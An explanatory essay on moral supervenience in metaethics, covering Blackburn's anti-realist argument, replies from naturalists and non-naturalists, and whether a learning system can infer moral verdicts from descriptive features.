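# Moral supervenience and whether AI can learn moral judgments from natural facts

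## What does it mean to say that there is no moral difference without a natural difference?

Moral supervenience is the thesis that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural way. If one act is right and another is wrong, there must be some other difference between them, such as who got hurt or what the agent intended. The thesis belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true.

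The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it matched the first in how much the manager took and how, the trust the customers had placed in the manager, what became of the money, and every short-term and long-term consequence. A similar act might be right if, for instance, the money paid a ransom, but then the two acts would differ in what the manager did with the money.

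Philosophers used this idea before they called it supervenience. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, drew from it a practical rule against special pleading, that someone who condemns in others what they permit themselves ought to be able to point to a difference. G. E. Moore relied on it in 1922 to explain intrinsic value, the worth a thing has in itself. The word "supervenience" entered ethics with R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* in 1952, though according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hare wrote as if readers already knew the word. Hare gave the example of St Francis. If Francis was a good man, then anyone with exactly his character, conduct and circumstances would have to be good too.

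Sidgwick and Moore were moral realists. They held that there are moral facts, which people try to describe when they make moral judgments. Realists disagree about what those facts consist in. Reductive naturalists think a moral property is nothing over and above some natural property; goodness, for example, might simply be pleasantness. Non-naturalists think moral properties are a distinct and irreducible kind. Hare belongs to a different tradition, whose present form is expressivism. On that view, a person who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it, or a plan about what to do, rather than a belief about a moral fact. So many arguments in metaethics start from supervenience because nearly all these philosophers accept some version of it, though they do not all accept the same one.

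### Weak and strong supervenience

The slogan leaves open whether the two things have to belong to the same possible world. A possible world, in this usage, is a complete way things could have been, down to the last detail; the actual world is one of them. Weak supervenience is the claim that within any one world, things alike in their base properties are alike morally. ("Base properties" is the neutral name for whatever moral properties supervene on, usually the natural ones.) Let M be the family of moral properties and B the family of base properties:

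□ (∀F in M)(∀x) [Fx → (∃G in B)(Gx & (∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

The box means "necessarily", so the formula means that, necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it also has some base property G, and everything that has G has F. G can be as complicated as needed, up to a full description of the act and its surroundings.

Strong supervenience is the claim that things alike in base properties are alike morally even when they belong to different worlds. It takes one more box, as in the formula that Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, works with:

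□ (∀F in M)(∀x) [Fx → (∃G in B)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

With the inner box, anything that has G also has F in every possible world. Without it, everything that has G in a given world must also have F in that world, but things that have G in another world may lack F.

An example shows the difference between weak and strong supervenience. In a possible "utilitarian" world, the right acts are exactly those that maximise happiness. In a possible "Kantian" world, they are exactly those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Suppose that someone in each world breaks a promise and thereby brings about the most happiness available, and that the two acts are identical in every natural detail. The act is right in the utilitarian world but, we can suppose, wrong in the Kantian one. This is consistent with weak supervenience,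 because within each world, acts that are naturally alike are also morally alike. But it violates strong supervenience, because whatever natural property is chosen as G for the act in the utilitarian world, its duplicate in the Kantian world also has that property and is not right. Anyone who accepts strong supervenience therefore has to say that at least one of these worlds is impossible.

Most philosophers do say that. Väyrynen sees no reason why it should matter whether the duplicate of St Francis is actual or merely possible. If Francis's life made him good, the same life would have made anyone good, anywhere.

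### What kind of "cannot"

Each box stands for necessity, and philosophers distinguish several kinds. A claim is conceptually necessary when the concepts involved guarantee its truth, as with "all bachelors are unmarried". It is metaphysically necessary when it holds in every way things could have been, whether or not the concepts reveal it. For example, nothing could be gold without having 79 protons in each atom, but chemists had to discover that. The philosopher Kit Fine more recently added normative necessity, which is modelled on the necessity of natural laws. Just as the laws of physics make it impossible for anything to travel faster than light, a basic moral law such as "pain is bad" would make it impossible for a state to be good merely because it hurt.

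Reading both boxes as conceptual is implausible. It implies that every wrong act has some natural description that entails its wrongness through the meanings of words alone, so anyone who accepted the description but denied the wrongness would be misusing language. Yet utilitarians and Kantians have long disagreed without either side misunderstanding the word "wrong". A common repair is to read the outer box as conceptual and the inner one as metaphysical. Anyone who grasps the concept of wrongness then knows that some natural features guarantee it, but may need much moral inquiry to learn which ones.

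Hare and Simon Blackburn, the best-known expressivist writer on the subject, kept the conceptual reading and settled for weak supervenience. In *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, Franzén says they mistook what needed explaining. This mattered because Blackburn later based an argument against moral realism on the conceptual reading.

Hare's evidence that even the outer box is conceptual was that listeners are baffled when somebody insists that two acts are alike in every other respect and yet one is right and the other wrong. They begin to suspect that the speaker does not understand the words. Critics answer that this bafflement may show only how obvious the thesis seems, because when a person appears to deny the obvious, we charitably assume they are confused about words. Confusion is also a poor explanation when the denial comes with reasons, since a philosopher who has read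 Hare and argues against him at length probably understands what "wrong" means.

The claims so far concern properties. In 1988, James Klagge distinguished them from a claim about people who judge, which he called ascriptive supervenience. It says that it is a mistake to judge two cases morally different while believing them alike in all base respects. Suppose a magistrate believes that two thefts match in every respect, but condemns one thief and excuses the other. If strong supervenience is true, at least one of the magistrate's beliefs is false, either a verdict or the belief that the cases match. But one can also criticize the magistrate for being unjustified, misusing the concept of wrongness, or being unfair, and none of these criticisms requires that moral properties exist. This makes ascriptive supervenience attractive to expressivists, and it is one of the few claims they and realists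 agree on.

### Covariation is not explanation

Supervenience is easy to confuse with grounding, the relation in which one fact holds because of another. The betrayal of trust or the harm to the client might be what made the bank manager's act wrong. If wrongness supervenes on the natural facts, a duplicate of the act would be wrong too, but this does not show which of those facts made the act wrong.

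Grounding also differs from supervenience in that nothing grounds itself and grounding runs only one way. Every family of properties trivially supervenes on itself, and two families can supervene on each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a circle. Its area cannot differ without a difference in its radius, and vice versa, but the two cannot ground each other. Supervenience can also hold between unrelated things. Since 2 + 2 is 4 in every possible world, the sum can never differ, so it cannot differ without a difference in the colour of somebody's T-shirt, though the T-shirt has nothing to do with it. Blackburn himself called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and thought the interest lay in the reason why it holds.

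For the same reason, the thesis has almost no moral content. It requires only that cases alike in every natural respect receive the same moral judgment, and an appalling moral outlook can meet that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the thesis is compatible with the principle that everyone ought always to do whatever one particular person wants.

### Why believe it

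Philosophers have seldom argued for supervenience at length, because most consider it obvious. Two of the reasons they have given for it stand out.

One argument generalises from cases. The exercise with the bank manager works just as well for genocide or for insulting a neighbour's hat. Each case yields a necessary connection between a moral verdict and a set of natural facts. A single general thesis accounts for all of these, and a theorist who rejects it has to accept an endless list of separate connections with no pattern behind them.

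The other reason comes from Sidgwick. He observed that we accept an arbitrary element in our descriptions of the physical world, because explanations run out and some things just happened to be so at the start. But he thought that about right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". It would be very strange to learn that cruelty just happens to be wrong around here. Sidgwick's point favours the strong thesis over the weak one, because a world in which the utilitarian principle just happens to be true contains that sort of accident. The cases alone might not favour the strong thesis, since ordinary comparisons are seldom between different possible worlds.

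A related argument appeals to grounding. Michael Smith holds that no moral claim can be "barely true"; something must make it true, and ultimately that must be a fact about base properties. Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, accepts that the same reasons demand the same verdict but doubts that those reasons must ultimately rest on anything non-moral. Suppose an act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. The harm was gratuitous because nothing justified it, and the person was innocent because they had done nothing wrong. Each answer uses another moral word, and Roberts sees nothing in our concepts that guarantees the series will end in a purely natural description. The objection counts against treating supervenience as a conceptual truth that any competent speaker could certify, but it does not show that supervenience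 is false. A duplicate of the cruel act might still have to be cruel, even if nobody could explain why in non-moral terms.

### What is the base?

Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 2009 that nobody has described the base in a way all parties should accept. If the base is natural properties and there could be gods or spirits, two worlds might agree in every natural respect but differ morally because of how the spirits treated one another. Widening the base to all non-moral properties doesn't work if a hedonist is right that goodness is the same property as pleasantness. Pleasantness would then be a moral property, so two situations that differed only in how pleasant they were would differ morally without differing in any non-moral way. Widening the base to all properties avoids counterexamples but makes the thesis trivial, since a moral difference is already a difference in properties.

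Tristram McPherson offers a way round this, which Väyrynen adopts. On this proposal, a base property is anything that is neither an irreducible moral property of the kind non-naturalists believe in nor something whose correct analysis has to mention one. Spirits and pleasures then both go into the base. The resulting thesis is trivially true for a naturalist, because moral properties are themselves base properties and supervene on themselves, but it is a substantial commitment for a non-naturalist. Sturgeon could fairly reply that this difference makes the thesis hardly neutral. But he is a naturalist who accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural. He objects to using supervenience as a premise that nobody may question, and this objection doesn't change the verdict on the bank manager.

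### Could the basic principles have been different?

In 2018, Anandi Hattiangadi went further and denied that supervenience holds with conceptual or metaphysical necessity. A world naturally just like ours in which utilitarianism is true seems conceivable, and so does one in which Kantianism is true. What we can coherently conceive is generally a good guide to what is possible, and if both worlds are possible, strong supervenience fails. Alison Hills had argued similarly from specific examples. People balk at imagining that Hitler did everything he did and was a moral paragon, but they can easily imagine that a certain kindly lie is permissible, or that it is impermissible. Hills concludes that people resist the first case more out of distaste than because it is impossible.

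The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its being 100 or 110, but doesn't think that some possible plutonium has 100 protons and some other possible plutonium has 110. If any has 100, all of it does. Likewise, someone can be unsure which moral theory is true without thinking that each is true in some possible world. The reply works well against an argument that rests only on conceivability, but it is easier for a naturalist to give, because a naturalist can say that "right" refers to something with a hidden natural make-up, much as "plutonium" does. A non-naturalist doesn't believe in such a make-up and needs some other account of why different moral theories can't be true in different possible worlds.

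In *What is normative necessity?* (2020), Gideon Rosen starts from that difficulty. He assumes non-naturalism and Fine's theory of metaphysical necessity, on which every such necessity has its source in the essences of things, such as what it is to be gold or to be Socrates. Strong supervenience implies that there is a natural condition, perhaps an infinitely long list of complete descriptions, that all and only right acts meet in every possible world. (Frank Jackson uses the same implication to argue that moral properties have descriptive equivalents.) On Fine's theory, this match is metaphysically necessary only if the essences of things secure it. In Väyrynen's reconstruction, the natural items on the list cannot do so, because nothing about what it is to be a proton concerns right and wrong. Rightness cannot do so either, because its nature, as the non-naturalist conceives it, does not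 involve most of what is on the list. So no essence secures the match, and it is not metaphysically necessary.

Rosen therefore proposes that supervenience holds only with normative necessity, where a claim is normatively necessary if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. The proposal concerns the "pure" moral principles at the bottom of ethics. On anyone's view, less basic principles are contingent. To borrow a case from Väyrynen's *Against Moral Contingentism* (2021), kicking dogs for fun would not have been wrong if dogs had shells like armadillos and did not mind. On Rosen's account, the pure principles hold however the natural facts vary, but in some remote possible worlds other pure principles hold instead. This preserves much of the appeal of supervenience, because when we ask whether a duplicate of St Francis would have been good, we hold our own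 principles fixed and the answer is yes.

James Dreier objects that the view makes our moral standing a matter of luck. If the pure principles could have been different while everything natural stayed the same, then the love with which parents raise their children might have been evil. The parents would not have known, since their beliefs would have been the same as they are now. It is hard to believe that they are merely lucky. Rosen's definition weakens the objection somewhat, because no change in the natural facts would have made that love wrong, so the parents' luck does not depend on their circumstances staying the same. But the view still implies that nothing explains why these principles hold rather than monstrous ones, which is the brute variation Sidgwick thought we could not admit.

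Väyrynen adds a worry about authority. Suppose Wayne is your exact natural duplicate in a world where utilitarianism is true, while your world is Kantian. Wayne must push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and you must not. The only difference between you is which world each of you drew in what Väyrynen calls a "modal lottery", and it is unclear why that should have any authority over how either of you lives. Hattiangadi had anticipated part of this complaint, pointing out that hardly anyone is troubled by the thought that the laws of nature might have been different. But people deliberate about which moral principles to accept, whereas nobody deliberates about which laws of physics to obey. The arguments they use, about separate persons or the sum of happiness, seem equally good or bad in both worlds.

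In *Standing up for supervenience* (2024), Bart Streumer defends the traditional thesis that if two possible worlds have exactly the same distribution of descriptive properties, they have exactly the same distribution of normative ones. Streumer argues that the consequences of denying this thesis are far harder to accept than the denial of key premises in the arguments against it. This reasoning counts against Rosen's argument, which relies on a contested theory about the source of all metaphysical necessity. It is easier to doubt that theory than to suppose that loving one's children might have been an atrocity.

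In *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience* (2025), Matt Bedke argues that the pure moral principles can be contingent even if there is no moral difference without a descriptive one. Everyone else in the dispute treats these two ideas as incompatible. Bedke thinks they are compatible because any difference in pure moral principle entails a descriptive difference. If so, the utilitarian world and the Kantian world could not have been exact descriptive duplicates, and Rosen's claim that the principles are contingent would give no reason to think that a second, identical embezzlement could have been right.

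## Does supervenience count against moral realism?

Simon Blackburn argued that moral realists accept supervenience but cannot explain it. He made the case in a 1971 paper, "Moral Realism", reworked it in his 1984 book *Spreading the Word*, and revised it again a year later in "Supervenience Revisited". The argument rests on two claims:

- It is a conceptual truth that things alike in every natural respect are alike morally.
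- No natural description, however full, conceptually entails a moral one.

Take the bank manager again. Let N be a complete natural description of the embezzlement, and imagine worlds in which several acts fit N.

| World | Acts that fit N | Conceivable? |
|---|---|---|
| All-wrong | All of them are wrong | Yes |
| None-wrong | None of them is wrong | Yes |
| Mixed | Some are wrong and some are not | No |

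The all-wrong and none-wrong worlds are both conceivable because N entails neither that an act is wrong nor that it isn't. Supervenience excludes the mixed world. In his 1985 review of the book for the journal *Mind*, Crispin Wright gives Blackburn's definition of supervenience, which has two parts. With W for "wrong", this is true:

□ [(∃x)(Nx & Wx) → (∀y)(Ny → Wy)]

but this is not:

□ (∀y)(Ny → Wy)

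So if any N-act is wrong they all are, yet N-acts don't have to be wrong.

Most pairs of properties don't behave like this. Having brown eyes doesn't entail being left-handed, so we can conceive of a world where all brown-eyed people are left-handed, one where none are, and one where only some are. If wrongness is a real property of acts, and no natural description entails it, we would expect to be able to conceive of a world where some acts fitting a given natural description are wrong and others aren't. Blackburn wrote that for the realist it is as though N-people who act rightly and N-people who act wrongly both exist, but "there is a ban on them travelling to the same place". He thought the realist had no explanation of the ban.

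The definition needs repair because, as Wright noticed, the formula holds trivially if only one thing could ever fit N. The fact that he was wearing no tie would then supervene on his exact location, because nobody else could be there. The obvious remedy is to require that several things could fit N. Wright thought this requirement would cause trouble in aesthetics, where an original painting may be worth more than a perfect copy just because of its origin, but it doesn't undermine the moral argument.

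### Can expressivists explain the ban?

In Blackburn's own explanation, people use moral attitudes to choose between options that differ in their natural features. Someone who could approve of one act while condemning its exact natural duplicate would get no guidance from these attitudes, because nothing they could find out about the two acts would help them choose. On this view, the ban on mixed worlds is a rule of moral practice, and expressivists don't need to explain how moral properties are connected to natural ones.

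Other expressivists have offered similar explanations. Hare thought that we moralise partly to teach others our standards, and learners can pick up a standard only if it follows a pattern they can recognise. Allan Gibbard, who treats moral judgments as plans, derives supervenience from a requirement that plans be consistent.

Wright answered Blackburn with the example of a comedian. If any judgments merely project our responses, judgments about what is funny do, yet we may laugh at a joke once and not the next time. A good comedian can still plan an act, because predicting roughly when people will laugh is enough. Moral attitudes could likewise guide decisions if they were fairly predictable, which is much less than supervenience demands. The joke is a doubtful counterexample, because the audience already knows the punchline at the second telling, and that is a natural difference between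 the two. Franzén also lists "funny" among the words for which supervenience seems to hold. It sounds very odd to say that two performances were exactly alike except that one was funny. But Wright's point about prediction doesn't depend on jokes, and it is not obvious how Blackburn's explanation could be defended against it.

Nick Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon raised two further difficulties. The first is that a requirement can be useful without being a conceptual truth. It is useful for road signs to be uniform across a country, but someone who imagines a different one hasn't misunderstood the word "sign". The second is that people make decisions only in situations fairly close to their own, so they have no practical need for consistency between this world and one with different laws of physics, whereas supervenience covers both. Gibbard's critics similarly ask why a planner must be consistent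 across such a wide range of possible situations.

Franzén offers expressivists a better way to explain supervenience across possible worlds. Hare had reasoned that if our tastes had been different, other things would have been nice, and by the same reasoning kicking dogs would not have been wrong if we had never disapproved of it. Blackburn rejects that conclusion because, when we consider a world where people kick dogs and think nothing of it, we judge the kicking by the attitudes we actually have. Franzén compares these attitudes to glasses that we keep on whichever world we imagine. Two natural duplicates look alike through the same glasses even if they are in different worlds, so this explanation covers strong supervenience as well as weak.

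Strandberg (2023), in *Realist dependence and irrealist butterflies*, doubts that expressivists are entitled to the strong thesis. The necessity in that thesis is most plausibly metaphysical, and metaphysically necessary connections hold between properties, whereas expressivists explain supervenience through attitudes and beliefs. An expressivist who accepts Franzén's picture could reply that calling the connection necessary just means that the glasses never come off. This reinterprets the necessity, and a realist will think it leaves something out.

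James Dreier's 2015 challenge is to Blackburn's quasi-realism in particular. A quasi-realist starts with attitudes and tries to justify talking as realists do, including saying that moral judgments can be true and that acts have moral properties. Dreier argues that anyone who says this must also explain why those properties supervene. A rule that doctors must give identical patients identical diagnoses would explain why the diagnoses agree, but not why the patients have the same disease. Similarly, explaining why people must judge duplicates alike doesn't yet explain why the duplicates are morally alike.

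A quasi-realist can reply that "duplicates are alike morally" is itself a moral claim, like "treat like cases alike", and that we should defend it on moral grounds. Blackburn seems to have replied this way in 1998. But realists such as Matthew Kramer and T. M. Scanlon also explain supervenience in moral terms, so the reply gives the quasi-realist no advantage over them. Wright had seen the general problem in 1985, which is that the more successfully quasi-realists reproduce what realists say, the harder it is for them to state what they deny.

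### Is there anything to explain?

Many critics think Blackburn's puzzle disappears once we replace weak supervenience with strong. Suppose that acts fitting N are in fact wrong. If strong supervenience is true, they are wrong in every possible world. The none-wrong world and the mixed world are then both impossible, because each contains an N-act that isn't wrong, and there is no separate ban on mixing to explain. Sydney Shoemaker, reviewing Blackburn's book in 1987, said that Blackburn was "trying to explain a non-fact".

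Strandberg gives a further reason to hold the strong thesis. Moral philosophers constantly test principles on imaginary cases. If natural duplicates in different worlds could differ morally, we could learn nothing about a real act from a verdict about an imagined one.

Shoemaker's objection works against the 1984 version of the argument, which Blackburn put in terms of possible worlds. Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, recommends going back to the 1971 version, which doesn't mention worlds and concerns what people can know a priori (without investigating the facts). They can know a priori that there is no moral difference without a natural one, but they can't know a priori, of any natural description, that whatever fits it is wrong. This combination calls for an explanation even if the none-wrong world is metaphysically impossible, because a person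 can know the general truth without knowing which of the two unmixed worlds is impossible.

Noonan also questions the comparison between St Francis and a merely possible duplicate. Someone who bought a losing lottery ticket last week was a possible winner, but only in the sense that this actual person could have won, not that a non-actual winner exists somewhere. Talk of a "possible person just like Francis" may similarly amount only to the claim that nobody could be just like Francis and not be good. If so, the contrast between duplicates in one world and duplicates in different worlds is less clear than Shoemaker's objection requires.

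In 2017, Alexander Miller defended Blackburn's argument against the widespread view that strong supervenience defeats it. According to Noonan, Miller thinks that philosophers who formulate supervenience as a relation between worlds are confusedly trying to state a rule about moral concepts. Miller draws on Kant's objection to the ontological argument for God's existence. Kant held that saying a thing exists does not add a property to its description, and a merely possible Francis is supposed to differ from the real one only in not existing.

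Cole Mitchell argued in the same year that many objections to Blackburn's argument miss its point. On his reading, the argument survives them but needs supporting steps that Blackburn never clearly supplied. He also takes it to threaten any theory that treats moral evaluation in a realist-friendly way, even if the theory isn't labelled realist. This makes the argument more ambitious, but it also makes Dreier's challenge harder for Blackburn to avoid, because quasi-realism was designed to accommodate realist talk.

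Miller and Noonan are right that strong supervenience doesn't remove the puzzle about knowledge, but it does change what a realist has to explain. The realist must show how a general connection could be obvious to anyone who has the concepts even though its details are not, a task that has precedents outside ethics.

### How naturalists can answer

Frank Jackson rejects the claim that natural descriptions never entail moral ones. He thinks a complete analysis of moral terms would let us deduce moral conclusions from descriptive information. The none-wrong world would then contain a hidden contradiction. The main obstacle to this view is G. E. Moore's open question argument. Given any natural description, such as "it maximises pleasure", it still seems sensible to ask whether the thing described is good, which suggests that the description and "good" don't mean the same. Philosophers disagree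 about how much this proves, since a correct analysis need not be obvious. Dreier complained in 1992 that Blackburn simply assumes realists like Jackson are wrong.

A partial analysis would not answer Blackburn's argument, because the puzzle would still arise for any moral truths that don't follow from natural descriptions. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that several substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, but they don't say that all necessary moral truths are.

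Dreier's own suggestion was more modest. If the concept of a moral property is partly the concept of some natural property or other, then we can know in advance that natural duplicates are moral duplicates. Finding out which natural property it is takes further work. Shafer-Landau similarly says that concepts give us only a limited insight into reality, so we shouldn't be surprised when we can learn a general connection from them but not the particulars. His *Supervenience and moral realism* (1994) had also considered the reply that supervenience needs no explanation.

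Noonan shows in detail how such a concept could work, starting with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but a person can understand the name without knowing this. Suppose that Ann and Bob know exactly the same people. We can tell at once that if Ann knows Julius, so does Bob. But we cannot work out from a complete list of Ann's acquaintances, which includes Judson, whether she knows Julius unless we also know who invented the zip. This example has the same form as Blackburn's two claims and is not mysterious.

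Moral words could work like "Julius". Noonan borrows an account from David Hume, on which "virtue" names whatever natural property is common to just those character traits that give us a feeling of approval when we contemplate them. Hume thought that the property was being useful or agreeable to oneself or to others. If he was right, this is a discovery that a competent speaker could deny. But nobody who understood the word could think that two traits with all the same natural properties might differ in whether they were virtues. Wright had already raised this possibility in his review, saying that moral qualities might have to be natural ones even though only experience could show which.

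On this view, right and wrong don't depend on what people happen to feel. The feeling of approval only picks out the property, just as "the inventor of the zip" picks out Judson, who would have been the same man if he had invented nothing. If eating fish is wrong, it would still have been wrong even if we had all approved of it.

A possible objection is that the method proves too much. If "water" meant "the chemical kind that fills our rivers", it would be a conceptual truth that chemically identical samples are both water or both not, and a similar account of "pain" would make it a conceptual truth that physical duplicates have the same pains. But Descartes thought that physically identical people could differ mentally, and he wasn't misusing the word "pain". Noonan agrees, and concludes that "water" and "pain" don't work like "Julius". Moral words do, because we can't make sense of the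 suggestion that one of two natural duplicates is good and the other evil. Philosophers who deny that supervenience is a conceptual truth will reject this, but they also reject Blackburn's starting point.

The more serious problem concerns disagreement. The account fixes the meaning of moral words by what "we" approve of, and "we" can refer to different groups. Noonan imagines a conversation with a medieval samurai who says that honour killing is not wrong. If the samurai's "we" refers to another community, he and his modern critic may be talking about different properties and not contradicting each other. Many people will find that hard to accept. Still, this is a problem about what moral words refer to, which naturalists had to face anyway, and it doesn't support the objection that they cannot explain supervenience.

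McPherson (2012), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, doubts that there is much of a puzzle. If people believe in supervenience because they generalise from clear cases like the bank manager's, it is unsurprising that they can be confident of the general thesis while unsure about hard cases. It would be surprising only if they accepted the thesis without being sure of any case.

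### The cost to non-naturalists

McPherson's own argument is metaphysical and challenges only non-naturalists. It relies on the principle that it counts significantly against a theory if the theory includes necessary connections that nothing explains. This is weaker than the dictum credited to Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Taken strictly, Hume's dictum is hard to defend, because being scarlet and being red are different properties, yet everything scarlet must be red. McPherson's principle allows this connection, because what it is to be red explains it.

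Reductive naturalists have no such connection to explain, because they hold that moral properties are natural properties. Non-naturalists hold that the two are distinct kinds of property, and the more distinct they are, the stranger it is that things can never differ morally without also differing naturally. McPherson concludes that supervenience is a substantial problem for non-naturalism, though not necessarily a decisive one.

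Non-naturalists can't explain supervenience by appealing to concepts. If it were true by definition that nothing counts as a moral property unless it supervenes, we would know that moral properties supervene, but not why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to learning that they supervene from an infallible oracle.

It is also not enough to point out that mental properties may depend on the brain without being reducible to it. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, argues against Shafer-Landau that explanations that work in the philosophy of mind may not carry over to ethics. A functionalist, for example, says that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, as a candy machine is anything that takes money and dispenses candy. If only natural things can play the role, supervenience follows. But a non-naturalist who said the same about wrongness would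 be giving up the claim that wrongness is its own kind of property.

Stephanie Leary has proposed that "hybrid" properties link base properties to moral ones. It is part of a hybrid property's essence that anything with certain base properties has it, and that anything that has it also has a certain moral property. If pain were a hybrid, its essence would explain both why certain bodily states bring pain and why pain is bad. The essence of badness would not have to involve bodily states, so badness would remain irreducible. This is a real explanation, and it is more than most non-naturalists have offered. Critics such as David Faraci deny that it meets the supervenience challenge. One can still ask why any property should have an essence that connects two otherwise unrelated kinds of property, and the proposal needs enough hybrids to cover every moral fact.

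Other non-naturalists appeal to fundamental moral laws. On this view, the full explanation of why Alice's state is bad includes both the fact that she is in pain and a law that pain makes a state bad. If natural facts and moral laws together fix every moral fact, and the laws are the same in all possible worlds, then natural duplicates have to be moral duplicates. But the laws are then necessary connections between distinct properties, and we can ask why they hold. Some philosophers think explanations of this kind always depend on laws, in metaphysics generally as well as in ethics. If they are right, non-naturalists are no worse off than anyone else in relying on laws, but they still have to explain why the moral laws could not have been different. Rosen thinks the laws could have been different, and so gives up strong supervenience.

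Some non-naturalists accept that the connection has no explanation. *Explaining Supervenience* (Zangwill 1997) holds that some supervenience relations have no further explanation. David Enoch grants that an explanation would be better, but thinks that lacking one matters little in choosing between theories. A non-naturalist may believe, for instance, that only irreducible moral facts could have real authority over what we do, and may reasonably think that this matters more than one unexplained necessity.

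How small a drawback this is depends partly on what else one believes. Enoch's position conflicts with Fine's theory that every metaphysical necessity has its source in the essences of things. It also exempts ethics from a method philosophers use everywhere else, which is to treat a necessary connection as a sign of some deeper relation and look for that relation. A non-naturalist who makes this exception should be able to say what is special about ethics.

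## Can a machine learn moral judgments from descriptive features?

A system that learns from labelled examples receives descriptions of many cases, each with a label such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Each description lists the case's descriptive features, which are the non-moral facts supplied to the system. The system adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels, and its makers then test it on new cases.

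Supervenience makes moral status a function of the base facts in the mathematical sense, so each complete base description has exactly one moral status. If moral status could vary while all the base facts stayed the same, no system that judged acts from those facts could be fully reliable, however much information it had. Weak supervenience is enough for a machine that learns from real acts and judges real acts. If some of its training examples are imaginary, it needs strong supervenience, which also covers duplicates in different possible worlds.

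### Jackson's descriptive equivalent

Frank Jackson drew a bolder conclusion from supervenience in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out a version of the argument for right acts. Take every possible right act and give each one a complete natural description, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call these descriptions D1, D2, D3 and so on. Every right act fits at least one of them. No other act fits any of them, because it would then match a right act in every natural respect and yet differ from it morally. Therefore:

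□ (∀x) [x is right ↔ (D1x or D2x or D3x or …)]

Rightness and the long "or" property are necessarily coextensive, which means that the same acts have them in every possible world. Jackson adds that necessarily coextensive properties are identical, and concludes that rightness is a descriptive property. Non-naturalists reject this last step. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles seem to them like different properties, although no triangle can have one without the other. The dispute does not affect whether a machine can identify right acts by their descriptive features, just as a program that sorts triangles by their sides will find all the equiangular ones whether or not the two properties are identical.

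The earlier step to coextension has also met an objection. Jackson started from the claim that any two worlds exactly alike descriptively are alike ethically. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that coextension follows only from stronger supervenience claims, which are more dubious. Suppose two people, one in each half of a perfectly symmetrical world, break a promise in exactly the same way. One acts rightly and the other wrongly, and every duplicate of this world contains the same mixture. Jackson's starting claim holds, because the duplicate worlds are ethically alike. But the two acts fit the same descriptions, so no list of descriptions can cover the right act without also covering the wrong one.

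Suikkanen avoids this problem by starting from strong supervenience, which compares individual acts. Most people who accept supervenience accept it for individual acts, since that is the kind the bank manager case illustrates. So Williamson's objection mainly shows that Jackson needed strong supervenience as a premise. Someone who denies strong supervenience, as Rosen does, can still reject the conclusion.

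Nobody could write the descriptive equivalent down. The philosopher Robert Brandom points out in his course notes (*Jackson—Week 6*, 2006) that if particles can occupy any point in continuous space, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers with which to number their descriptions. A complete description of the embezzlement would also be full of irrelevant detail, such as its distance from every grain of sand on Mars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), all sides generally agree that these "supervenience functions" are not moral principles, partly because they do not explain why any act is right.

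### Why a function may be impossible to learn

A function from descriptive features to moral judgments can exist without being learnable, as a small example shows. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Later the person learns that many more lives were lost as a result, and judges it wrong again.

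We can turn these three stages into three separate acts and describe each with three yes/no features. Any fact not yet mentioned counts as a "no".

| Breaks a promise | Saves a life | Costs more lives | Verdict given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| No | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | No | None |
| No | No | Yes | None |
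| No | Yes | Yes | None |

Three yes/no features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A verdict function labels each case "right" or "wrong", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each given verdict eliminates half of the remaining functions, so the three verdicts leave 32.

All 32 functions respect supervenience, because each gives identical cases the same verdict. But they differ on every case that has no verdict yet. For an act that saves a life, breaks no promise and causes no deaths, sixteen of the functions output "right" and sixteen output "wrong". The answer is obvious to us, but it does not follow from supervenience and the three examples.

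More features make the problem worse. Twenty yes/no features produce over a million possible cases. If the system had the complete base facts, it would almost never encounter the same case twice, since real acts always differ in some detail. Supervenience constrains only the verdicts on exact duplicates, so it would leave the verdict on nearly every new act open. A learner needs a further assumption, such as that similar cases usually deserve similar verdicts, or that simpler rules are more likely to be correct. Supervenience supports neither assumption, and in the promise example the verdict reverses twice, each time because of a single added fact.

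### When the features are incomplete

Suppose the system has no information about whether an act causes more deaths than it prevents. The second and third acts in the table then have the same description, since both break a promise and save a life, but one is right and the other is wrong. Whatever answer the system gives for that description, it will be wrong about one of them, and further training won't help. If one in ten acts fitting the description causes more deaths than it prevents, the system does best by classifying them all as right, and it will still be wrong a tenth of the time.

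The two acts differ in their base properties, so this is not a counterexample to supervenience. The input just omits the difference. Moral properties can supervene on all the facts without supervening on the facts a machine has. Brandom makes the same point with an extreme case, a vocabulary that can only distinguish things with a mass of at least one gram from everything else. Nobody thinks that moral differences always show up in that vocabulary.

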